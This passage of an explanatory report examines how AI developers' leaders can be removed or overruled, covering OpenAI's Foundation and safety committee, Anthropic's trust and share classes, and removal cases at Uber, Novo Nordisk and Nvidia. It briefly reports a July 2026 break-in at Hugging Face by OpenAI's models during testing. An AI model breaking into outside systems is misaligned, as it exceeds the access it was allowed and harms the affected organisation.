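A group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision.

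Holding back a model is like voting down a bill while leaving the government in office. When the doubt is about one model, this works much better than dismissing the company's leader. The committee doesn't have to find a new leader, it can point to test results to explain its decision, and employees are unlikely to resign in large numbers over a delay. If OpenAI's directors had had such a committee and accurate information in 2022, they could have held back the two additions to GPT-4 that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had not approved.

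The difficulty is getting accurate information. A committee can only halt what it knows to be unsafe or unreviewed, and Altman told the board that all three additions had approval. If overseers doubt the leader's candour and have no other sources inside the company, their power to halt releases depends on reports they no longer trust.

### The 2026 break-in as a test of the Foundation

California's incident-reporting law did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The break-in was therefore the kind of case that removal for lost confidence is meant for, because there was no clear breach of a rule but there was good reason to ask whether the people in charge were careful enough.

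The Foundation is not publicly known to have removed a commercial director or halted a release because of the break-in. It appointed Christiano two months later, which put an AI safety specialist on its board. But it presented his appointment as building on the governance structure agreed in 2025, so the appointment is weak evidence that it was responding to the break-in.

The Foundation's directors may have questioned Altman closely in private and changed the company's testing procedures. They may also have investigated the incident and concluded that he handled it well. Outsiders can't distinguish either possibility from inaction because, as Aprill points out, companies like OpenAI have to publish little about their governance. Not For Private Gain asked in September for more detail in a report that OpenAI was due to produce, so that the public and the attorneys general could judge its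 progress.

Parliaments leave a better public record. When the European Parliament voted down a motion to remove Ursula von der Leyen's Commission in July 2025, anyone could read the complaints, her answers and the result.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, just over a year after the state attorney general's office signed the terms with the company. The office now has to prove its accusations in court, whereas an overseer with the power to remove leaders can do so over lost confidence, without a court case.

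The Foundation could have acted in July, on less evidence, and changed who runs the company. California, which needs proof, acted four months later and is so far the only overseer known to have taken strong action. It will probably wait much longer for a judgment. Even if the state wins, the judgment will concern what OpenAI has already done, and the Foundation will still have to decide whether it trusts Altman with the next model.

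Nobody has yet seen the Foundation use its power against the company's management, so employees, investors and Altman himself have to guess whether it would. That doesn't establish that the Foundation has failed, since one serious incident in testing might not justify dismissing a chief executive.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its five classes of shares separate the right to profits from the right to vote. The table draws on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and on Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which describes the final version from November.

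| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

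General votes are votes on matters put to all shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The single Class F share decides every general vote if the founders agree. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%, and the founders keep that percentage even as they give away most of their wealth, as each has pledged to do.

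The seven founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board. They vote the Class F share as a group. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

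Suppose three founders want to remove Dario Amodei as a director, three want to keep him and one abstains. If the Class A votes are 60% for removal and 40% against, the founders' share of the vote also splits 60 to 40. Ordinary investors would then decide the outcome, which they can almost never do otherwise. He therefore needs the support of three of the other six founders, one of whom is his sister.

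The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date.

### How the trust chooses, and who chooses the trustees

As of October 2026, four of the trust's five trustee seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

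The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. Membership can change quickly. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, had joined, but he was not among the four trustees in October.

Before appointing a new trustee, the existing trustees must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. This would be harmless if the committee were independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on it. Nasdaq's rules don't require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee, because the trust's control of the board makes it a "controlled company". So if the trustees wanted to add a critic of the chief executive, she would learn of it before the appointment. The notice wouldn't let her veto the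 choice, but it would give her time to argue against it.

Anthropic's trustees choose directors and give advice. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the summary of the prospectus in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They cannot dismiss Dario Amodei. They also cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has that power at OpenAI.

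Anthropic's directors may not have the last word on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that they should.

The directors whom the trust elects owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, like any Delaware directors, and must use their own judgement rather than follow the trustees' instructions. Trustees who distrust the chief executive can ask the four directors to dismiss him, but a director who disagrees can refuse. The trustees would then have to replace that director.

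### Counting the votes at Anthropic

A removal that starts with the trustees takes two votes. The trustees first vote on replacing a director, and the new board then votes on the chief executive. With four trustees in office, three must agree to replace a director, assuming they decide by majority as they do when choosing new trustees.

In early October 2026, the trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was vacant because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. This list comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's reading of the charter before the listing.

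The next table assumes that the three directors elected by general vote all support the chief executive. It uses Delaware's default rules, under which at least four of the seven directors must attend and a motion needs a majority of those present to pass. Anthropic's own rules could be stricter.

| Situation | Directors present | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 7 | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |
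| All seats filled, but one trust-elected director disagrees | 7 | 3 | 4 | Stays |
| One trust seat vacant | 6 | 3 | 3 | Stays |
| One trust seat vacant; chief executive attends but abstains | 6 | 3 | 2 | Stays |
| One trust seat vacant; chief executive leaves the meeting | 5 | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |
| One trust seat vacant; his supporters all stay away | 3 | – | – | No valid meeting |

The trust's four directors are just enough to form a majority and to hold a valid meeting if nobody else comes. If one resigns, the remaining three can do neither, so the trust loses control of the board until it appoints a replacement. In this case, the seat was still empty more than four months later. Nothing suggests that the trustees left it empty to protect anyone, but to be able to remove a leader, they would need to fill vacancies quickly, ideally with a candidate already in mind.

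Zinner reports that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval sided with the chief executive, they could keep the seat empty and leave the trust stuck at three votes to three. The outcome would then depend on Razavi's seat or on one of the founders voting against the chief executive.

Some dissent among the other three is possible. Razavi was not a founder, and investors elected her under the old charter. But that seat now depends on the general vote, which the founders control, so a director who wants to keep it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

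A four-to-three vote against Dario Amodei would remove him only as chief executive. He would remain a director, because the founders control his seat, and the new chief executive would report to a board that included him and his sister. Amodei would also still own part of the company that holds the Class F share, unless its rules exclude founders who have left Anthropic. But the founders could not use that share to dismiss the trust's four directors. Directors at most founder-controlled companies lack this protection after dismissing a chief executive, because a founder with ordinary voting control can remove them.

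The count will change when the Class F share expires. Anthropic's board will then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. Shareholders can normally remove directors with staggered terms before those terms end only for cause, so the trust's power to replace its directors at will could depend on how Anthropic words an exception. Without one, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who refused to act against the chief executive.

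### The chief executive's casting vote

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties on the board. According to loops, this applied only if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would clearly be a conflict, so he could not have used the casting vote to save himself. It is uncertain whether the rule remains in the new charter that Anthropic adopted for its listing.

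The chief executive's casting vote would make little difference to a vote on his dismissal, because a tied motion fails and he would keep his job at three to three without using it. It would matter more in the weeks beforehand. Directors who had begun to doubt him might propose hiring an outside law firm to interview staff, or setting up a committee that excluded him. If the board split evenly on such a proposal, and he could persuade colleagues that it did not concern him personally, he might be able to defeat it and dictate an alternative. The OpenAI directors' lack of first-hand evidence in 2023 shows how much these preparatory decisions matter.

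### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust with an override. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who drafted the trust explained that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (May 2026), Fried and Reiter called this a "kill switch" and noted that its full details were not public.

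By loops' reading, the charter in force just before the listing did not contain the override. It allowed the trust's shares to be converted into ordinary ones only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. The override must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing brought in new voters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the October prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the prospectus's description of the share classes, in which employees' Class E shares vote only on limited matters. Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections, and the trust's powers are an obvious candidate for protection. Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure would require substantial agreement among several parties.

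Founders and employees can therefore probably change or end the trust's powers if they act together, but the founders probably cannot do so alone. Mowshowitz does not say in his one-line conclusion how large a majority of employees this would take, or whether Class A shareholders must also agree. It is also unclear whether "overrule" covers cancelling the trust's decisions or only amending the trust, which would be slower. If founders and employees can only amend the trust, they would first have to remove its right to elect directors, then elect a new board, which could then reinstate the chief executive. A successor would have at least some time to become established.

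The Class F share also makes it easier for the founders to reach a shareholder supermajority. Under a hypothetical rule that an override needs two-thirds of all general votes, the founders would start with 50.1% and need only about a third of the Class A votes. If the rule required three-quarters, they would need about half. A rule that once required the founders to persuade most of the investors could now require them to persuade far fewer.

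If Mowshowitz is right, a popular leader, his closest colleagues and the staff could overrule Anthropic's trust by voting. Nearly the same groups at OpenAI defeated its board in 2023, but they had to threaten to resign to do it.

Giving employees a vote might also stop the founders from abolishing the trust merely because it has become inconvenient. Employees of an AI developer know more about its safety practices than any investor, and many joined Anthropic because of them. An employee who quietly distrusted the chief executive could vote to keep the trust, whereas in 2023 even Altman's critics signed the letter demanding his return. This protection would depend heavily on whether employees vote in secret and how much they think they will lose from the dispute.

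### Secrecy, self-selection and the case for a failsafe

Critics have long complained that outsiders can't check how strong the trust is. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written while the trust's terms were unpublished, points out that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops made a similar complaint and asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to choose its directors in a particular way.

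Secrecy weakens a removal power even if the hidden terms are good, because directors deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive need to know whether the decision will stand. If they suspect that a supermajority could dissolve the trust within a week, they will hesitate, and the chief executive will know that dismissal is less likely.

Others worry about who the trustees are. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders helped to choose the original trustees, which might preserve Anthropic's mission or make the trust less independent. He called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The original trustees' influence continues because trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. The backgrounds of the current four trustees partly support this, since they have led large institutions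 and advised governments, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They might be good at judging whether a chief executive is honest but less able to tell whether his account of a model's behaviour is right.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* defends the design by arguing that trustees with no financial interest can balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. The Foundation, by contrast, has a financial interest, because its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's. The trust's drafters presented it in 2023 as a modest experiment, and the override as a safeguard in case it went wrong.

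Fried and Reiter give the fullest argument for such a safeguard, although they criticize both companies. They call such trustees and foundation directors "agents without principals". Investors cannot replace them, and nobody can tie their pay to results because nobody can measure how well they serve humanity. Most critics expect them to do too little, since a company needs investors' money and its employees' goodwill. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much, harming both the investors and their own cause.

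Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies set up a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private for two decades. In July 2021, the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Customers and several American states retaliated against Unilever, which lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever did the opposite of what the board wanted and gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that the board's setup was "an ill-considered arrangement" that he had assumed nobody would copy.

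Fried and Reiter place OpenAI in 2023 in the same category as Ben & Jerry's. The directors endangered the company, Altman came back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. That part of the comparison holds whatever their motives were. But the paper attributes the dismissal at least partly to the directors' safety mission, whereas WilmerHale concluded that it was about trust. Two cases are also little evidence, and the Ben & Jerry's board was dealing with a political question, which is very different from choosing a chief executive.

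The argument is still based on a real problem. If three trustees became convinced of something foolish, or came under the influence of a competitor or a government, they could take over a company with an expected market value of about $1.5 trillion. Somebody has to be able to stop them. Voters can replace a parliament through elections, but neither company has an equivalent.

Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the easier it is for others to dismiss the trustees, the less the trustees can do for the mission. Under the original design, outside investors held the override. They might have used it to protect their profits, but they were independent of the chief executive. If founders and employees now hold it, Dario Amodei belongs to the group that can override the body most likely to remove him, though as one of seven founders he cannot do so alone. A safeguard against bad trustees works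 best if the person they are judging has no part in using it.

### Resistance from people who have no vote

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all in Class N shares. Neither company can vote for or against a director, but both could still affect a dismissal, as Microsoft did at OpenAI without a board seat.

Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights that they could use in a dispute over its leadership. Google had a further $10 billion of financing on offer to Anthropic after the listing, subject to conditions, and the chipmaker AMD had up to $2.5 billion, which becomes available as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips. A supplier could delay a payment or interpret a condition strictly without taking a public position. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

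Anthropic is better placed to withstand this than OpenAI was in 2023. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private share sale, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the 12 months from the end of September, so new directors would probably have enough cash for the first year. They would be in a weaker position with employees, who can leave for a competitor regardless of the charter, and with the other founders, who include some of the most plausible successors. If those founders refused the job, the trust's four votes would create a vacancy that its directors had to fill from outside, as OpenAI's directors did when they appointed Emmett Shear.

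## Removals at other companies: founder control, and what made a removal hold

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI each control enough votes to replace the directors who are supposed to oversee them. Their boards could legally dismiss them, but either man could then replace the directors with ones who would reinstate him.

Founders usually get this power from dual-class stock. The public buys shares with one vote each, while the founders keep shares with more, commonly ten. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder's portion of the votes is

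10*s* / (1 + 9*s*).

This passes one half when *s* passes 1/11, so a founder needs only about 9.1% of the company to win every shareholder vote alone.

The arrangement is becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found more than one class of stock in 41% of US listings in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. It has not obviously hurt investors. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with dual-class stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These returns don't measure how carefully the companies behaved.

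| AI developer | Who holds the votes | Share of votes | Who can dismiss the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2025 proxy statement) | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members |
| Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% together (annual report for 2024) | Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% (regulatory filings before SpaceX bought xAI) | The board, but Musk can replace its members |

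Zuckerberg controls 61% of Meta's votes with less than 14% of its shares. In 2019, about 68% of the votes not held by insiders were cast for a proposal for an independent chair, which would have taken that post from him. This was close to a vote of no confidence by outside shareholders, but the proposal failed because he voted against it.

Google's co-founders, Page and Brin, control Alphabet only if they agree, since neither has a majority alone, and neither runs the company. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has no voting control and reports to Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, so he is much easier to remove than Zuckerberg or Musk. But Pichai is also responsible for Google's revenue. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Pichai could therefore dismiss Hassabis for being too careful as easily as for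 being reckless, and nobody outside the company would have a say.

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026. Anyone who wants to remove him from xAI now has to go through SpaceX's board and shareholders, who also have a rocket and satellite business to consider.

### What an independent director can still do

A director at one of these companies can't win a lasting vote against the founder, but still has some influence. Delaware law entitles directors to inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their position, so a director who doubts a report about a model's safety can ask for the test results. The director can also propose an outside investigation, which the founder would have to oppose in front of the rest of the board.

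Resigning can be more effective than staying and losing votes. If a director of a listed American company resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, securities rules require the company to disclose the disagreement within four business days and to publish any letter the director has written about it. A resignation letter about withheld safety tests would reach investors, journalists and regulators at once. However, a director can resign only once, and the founder would have a large say in choosing the replacement.

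Directors can also try to dilute the controlling shareholder. In May 2018 the board of CBS, an American broadcaster, feared that Shari Redstone, whose family's company held about 80% of CBS's votes, would force it to merge with Viacom. The directors voted to give all shareholders new voting shares, which would have cut her family's portion of the votes to about 17%. She had already changed the bylaws to stop them, and both sides went to court. They settled that September, before the court ruled on whether the plan was legal, and CBS dropped the plan. Founders can rule out such dilution in the charter, as Anthropic's did with a Class F share that new stock cannot dilute.

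### Uber, 2017

Investors who did not have a majority of the votes forced Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the taxi app Uber, out of his job. In February 2017 a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment that Uber had failed to deal with. A law firm then investigated the company's culture, and Kalanick went on leave on 13 June.

A week later, two partners of Benchmark, a venture capital firm, visited Kalanick at a hotel in Chicago with a letter from five large investors asking him to resign immediately. The New York Times reported that the five held more than a quarter of Uber's stock and about 40% of its votes. In a later court filing, Benchmark put Kalanick's own share of the votes at 16%. Neither side could decide the matter alone, so the investors had to persuade him. Mike Isaac, the reporter who broke the story, writes in *Super Pumped* (2019) that they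 were ready to make their demand public. Uber had lost $2.8 billion in 2016 and depended on investors for money. Kalanick resigned that night.

Uber had no successor ready, and no chief operating officer or chief financial officer. A committee of 14 executives ran the company. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for Kalanick's return.

Kalanick also stayed on the board and had the right to fill two other seats. Benchmark sued him in August, claiming that he had obtained control of the seats by deceiving investors. Later that month the board chose Dara Khosrowshahi, who ran the travel company Expedia, as chief executive. In September Kalanick filled both seats without consulting the other directors.

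The investors' victory became secure only when the board changed the voting rules. In October the directors agreed to abolish shares with extra votes as part of a deal for the Japanese company SoftBank to invest. The deal closed in January 2018, and Benchmark then dropped its lawsuit. Kalanick sold his shares and left the board at the end of 2019 without returning to power.

### Novo Nordisk, 2025

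Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has an overseer with voting control. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about 28% of the company's capital but holds about 77% of its votes through a separate class of shares.

By May 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had more than halved in under a year, as the American company Eli Lilly took customers from it. On 16 May Novo Nordisk announced that Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, its chief executive since 2017, would leave. The company said Jørgensen and the board had reached this conclusion together, and cited the market, the share price and the foundation's wish for more influence on the board. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had been chief executive before Jørgensen, joined the board's meetings as an observer.

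The company had no successor to announce, but Jørgensen stayed at work while the board looked for one. In late July it chose Maziar Mike Doustdar, who had worked there for more than 30 years and took over on 7 August. Shares fell by more than 20% on the day of the appointment, but Novo Nordisk also cut its sales forecast that day, so the fall does not show what investors thought of Doustdar.

The foundation then sought changes to the board itself. The directors wanted to add a few new members and keep some continuity, but the foundation wanted a larger change. On 21 October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would step down. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on 14 November, with Sørensen as chair. The foundation had 77% of the votes, so nobody could have blocked their election.

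The removal held, and the foundation did not have to prove misconduct. But the directors who had formally agreed to Jørgensen's departure lost their seats within six months. The foundation's power to dismiss a board for responding too slowly could also be used against one it considers too cautious. Sørensen chairs both the foundation and the company, so the foundation has the same problem as OpenAI's, where most of the people who should judge the company's board also sit on it.

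### Nvidia, November 2026

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which AI developers train their models. Jensen Huang had run it since he co-founded it in 1993. In May 2026 he owned roughly 3.5% of its shares (Thoelcke, 2026, *What Happens to Nvidia If Jensen Huang Steps Down?*), and each share carries one vote. Other shareholders could therefore outvote him far more easily than they could Zuckerberg, yet he returned to his job 11 days after leaving it.

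Sunny K S (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Is Out at Nvidia. How do you fire a founder?* that on 8 November Nvidia's board opened an independent inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The New York Times had reported that he had an affair with a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspected of spying for China. China denies this. Huang apologised for having been unfaithful to his wife. On 12 November he resigned as chief executive, president and director. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, the board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones as the company's first chair.

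Jones told analysts that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct (Hanson, 2026, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*). Press reports suggest that he had less choice. The directors met late on 11 November, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they were preparing to fire him (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting*). The New York Times, citing two people briefed on a call, reported that President Trump had urged Huang to stay before the board accepted his resignation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang’s Resignation*). Nvidia has confirmed neither report.

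The directors had a temporary replacement, Kress, but not a permanent one. Kress had been finance chief for 13 years and kept that job while running the company. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Lacks Clear Successor for Superstar CEO Who Built Company* (2026) had described the succession problem in January, so the directors could have foreseen it.

On the day Huang resigned, Nvidia's shares opened 12% to 14% lower, then recovered to about 4% down by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Employees posted thousands of comments on an internal forum, many of them calling for his return, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Broken and shattered’ Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang surrendered during resignation meeting*. Prominent technology founders joined a growing online campaign called "Stand With Jensen".

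On the morning of 17 November Huang offered to come back, but by the evening Jones had told investors that the directors did not intend to reinstate him. They had hired a search firm and were considering candidates from inside and outside the company. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Huang a 9% chance of becoming the next chief executive. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to nearly $116 billion, and its forecast for the next quarter beat analysts' expectations.

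The shares fell sharply over the rest of the week. On Sunday 22 November Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). The next morning the ten directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back as chief executive, president and director. Nvidia explained that, after a series of meetings with Huang, the board "was satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead", and that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that he posed no national security risk.

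It is therefore on record that the government influenced the decision, but it is harder to establish whether that influence was decisive. Trump says he convinced the board, but none of the directors would comment to the Associated Press, and they were under several other pressures. The sell-off was costing shareholders a great deal, the staff wanted Huang back, and the search had barely begun. The directors also reinstated him before finishing their own inquiry, although they promised to complete it.

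Many experts on corporate governance were scathing about Huang's reinstatement. *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Peter Cohan of Babson College, who thinks Huang has now learned "that he can do anything he wants, and he will get away with it". Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist, called the episode "the mark of crony capitalism". An expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) saw a "lack of courage".

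The directors' long service may have made it harder to resist. Three of the ten joined the board in 1993, the year Huang co-founded the company, and a fourth joined in 1997. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of governance, told the Associated Press that directors stop being independent after about eight years, and half of Nvidia's board had served longer than that. But the same directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation, so loyalty to him cannot be the whole explanation.

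The directors' decision to reinstate Huang is also defensible. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 34% on the day he returned. The analyst Dan Ives told Fortune that the board "had no choice". Part of the rise probably reflected relief that the uncertainty was over and that the White House was content, so it overstates how much investors valued Huang himself. Even so, a director who had kept him out would have had to explain the loss to shareholders.

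The board kept some of what it had gained. Jones remains chair. A new committee of independent directors oversees national security and export controls, and the company is hiring a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee rather than to Huang alone. These changes give the directors more information about Huang, though the directors have just shown that they find him very hard to replace.

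### Comparing the three

| | Uber, 2017 | Novo Nordisk, 2025 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Five investors | The controlling foundation, through the board | The board, which accepted a resignation |
| Votes behind the removal | About 40% of shareholder votes | About 77% of shareholder votes | All ten of the other directors |
| Leader's own votes | 16% | No significant holding | Roughly 3.5% |
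| Successor at the time | None; a committee of executives | None; the leader stayed until one was ready | An interim chief executive only |
| Staff | Over 1,000 asked for his return | No known revolt | Thousands of comments, many asking for his return |
| Investors | Leading investors demanded it | Share price had already more than halved | Shares fell, then rose by about a third when he returned |
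| Did it hold? | Yes, after a fight over board seats | Yes, but seven directors also left | No; he returned after 11 days |

Voting control explains part of this pattern. The foundation at Novo Nordisk had most of the votes and got its way twice in six months. Uber's investors had fewer and needed another half a year to make the removal hold. Yet Huang held only about 3.5% of Nvidia's votes and was back after 11 days. A leader without voting control can be almost impossible to remove if investors, staff and the government all believe the company needs that person. Sam Altman, who also had no voting control at OpenAI, returned even faster in 2023, for similar reasons.

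None of the three companies had a permanent successor when the departure became public. Uber and Novo Nordisk each took about ten weeks to find one, and both removals held. A removal seems more likely to hold if the old leader can't plausibly return during the search. Jørgensen had no campaign behind him, and Kalanick faced investors who had publicly staked their reputations on his going. Huang had offered to come back within a week, and his supporters could compare him only with a finance chief temporarily running the company. A named successor would have made the choice less lopsided, though it might not have changed the result.

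Performance also differed. Novo Nordisk's shares had collapsed and Uber was in a public crisis, whereas Nvidia was reporting record revenue. A leader is easier to replace when the company's owners are already losing money.

Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. Huang was more popular than Jørgensen, his company was doing better, the president supported him, and his board had no permanent successor. Any one of these differences might have been enough to explain the different outcomes. The cases are also famous, and a chief executive who leaves quietly and stays away attracts little attention, so dramatic reversals look more common than they are.

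None of the three cases was about AI safety. Uber's investors were worried about its culture and legal troubles, Novo Nordisk's foundation about competition, and Nvidia's board about Huang's conduct and national security. Nvidia's case is the closest, because its directors were judging Huang's candour and a risk to the public that they could not measure themselves. But they could ask the government for an opinion on that risk, while a board that distrusted a chief executive's account of a new AI model might have no such authority to ask.

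### Why boards seldom dismiss chief executives

Economists have studied thousands of departures, so their evidence is broader than any set of famous cases, but they mostly study how boards respond to poor financial results. Large American companies fire only about 2% of their chief executives a year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor asked how costly a dismissal would have to seem to boards to explain that rate.

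In Taylor's model, directors do not know how able the chief executive is. They learn from the company's profits each year, and dismiss the chief executive when

*expected gain from a replacement* > *cost of replacing*.

Shareholders bear part of the cost, for example in severance pay and disruption. The rest is personal to the directors, who may be friends with the chief executive or dislike confrontation. Taylor could not observe these costs directly, so he estimated the cost that would make the model produce as few dismissals as boards actually carry out. His estimate was at least $200 million. A board facing that cost would keep its chief executive even if directors believed that a replacement would be worth $150 million more to the company.

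Taylor attributes most of the $200 million to directors' personal reluctance and little to real losses for shareholders. He calculates that shareholder value would rise by 3% if this perceived cost vanished. The estimate assumes that the model is roughly right about how directors learn, and it describes an average large company. The swing in Nvidia's share price suggests that the real cost of losing a leader can occasionally be enormous, or at least that investors can think so.

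Boards also seem to judge chief executives partly on luck. *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, by Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan (2015), examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. It found that a slump across a whole industry, which no single executive causes, makes dismissal more likely. The probability of a forced departure doubles when an industry's performance falls from the best tenth to the worst tenth.

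This is discouraging for an overseer worried about safety, because a leader may be most likely to take risks with a powerful model when the whole industry is booming, which is when boards are least inclined to dismiss anyone. OpenAI in 2023 and Nvidia in 2026 were both growing very quickly when their directors tried to manage without their leaders.

But counting only open dismissals understates how often boards act. Kalanick and Huang both formally resigned, and Jørgensen left by what the company called a joint decision, so a researcher relying on official announcements could record no firings. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover*, Jenter and Katharina Lewellen (2021) avoid having to decide whether each departure was forced. They compare how often chief executives leave when results are poor and when they are very good. Suppose 14% leave each year across all companies but only 8% leave at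 the best performers. The 6-point difference is the departures that good results would have prevented. Using this method, they estimate that poor performance causes 38% to 55% of all changes of chief executive, far more than earlier counts of firings suggested.

Boards are therefore less passive than the 2% figure implies, but they respond to financial performance, which everyone can see. They have no comparable yearly figure for a chief executive's honesty or care. Jenter and Lewellen also find that boards learn slowly about a leader's ability even from financial results, so directors who have to rely on scattered incidents, as OpenAI's did, will probably take longer.

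The choice of successors is narrow too. Peter Cziraki and Jenter found in *The Market for CEOs* that more than 80% of new chief executives at large American companies had already been employees or directors of the company. Boards already knew more than 90% of the people they appointed, and hired another company's sitting chief executive only about 3% of the time. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, advised Nvidia's board not to hire an outsider because the company was too complicated. An AI developer's board would probably also have to choose from the leader's own colleagues. It can find out which of them would take the job only by asking people who may tell the leader.

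## Removal by a public supervisor: what banking allows and AI law does not

Bank supervisors, the public agencies that license banks and monitor how managers run them, can force out a chief executive whom the board and shareholders want to keep. In Britain, the euro area and the United States, they can remove a manager without suing first. As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union, California or New York, and no US federal practice, gives a public body that power over the leader of an AI developer.

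Supervisors' powers fall between removal for lost confidence and removal for proven fault. A supervisory agency can remove a manager without first going to trial, but it has to apply a legal test, give its reasons and hear the manager's reply. A court or tribunal can review the decision.

### Britain: approval that regulators can withdraw

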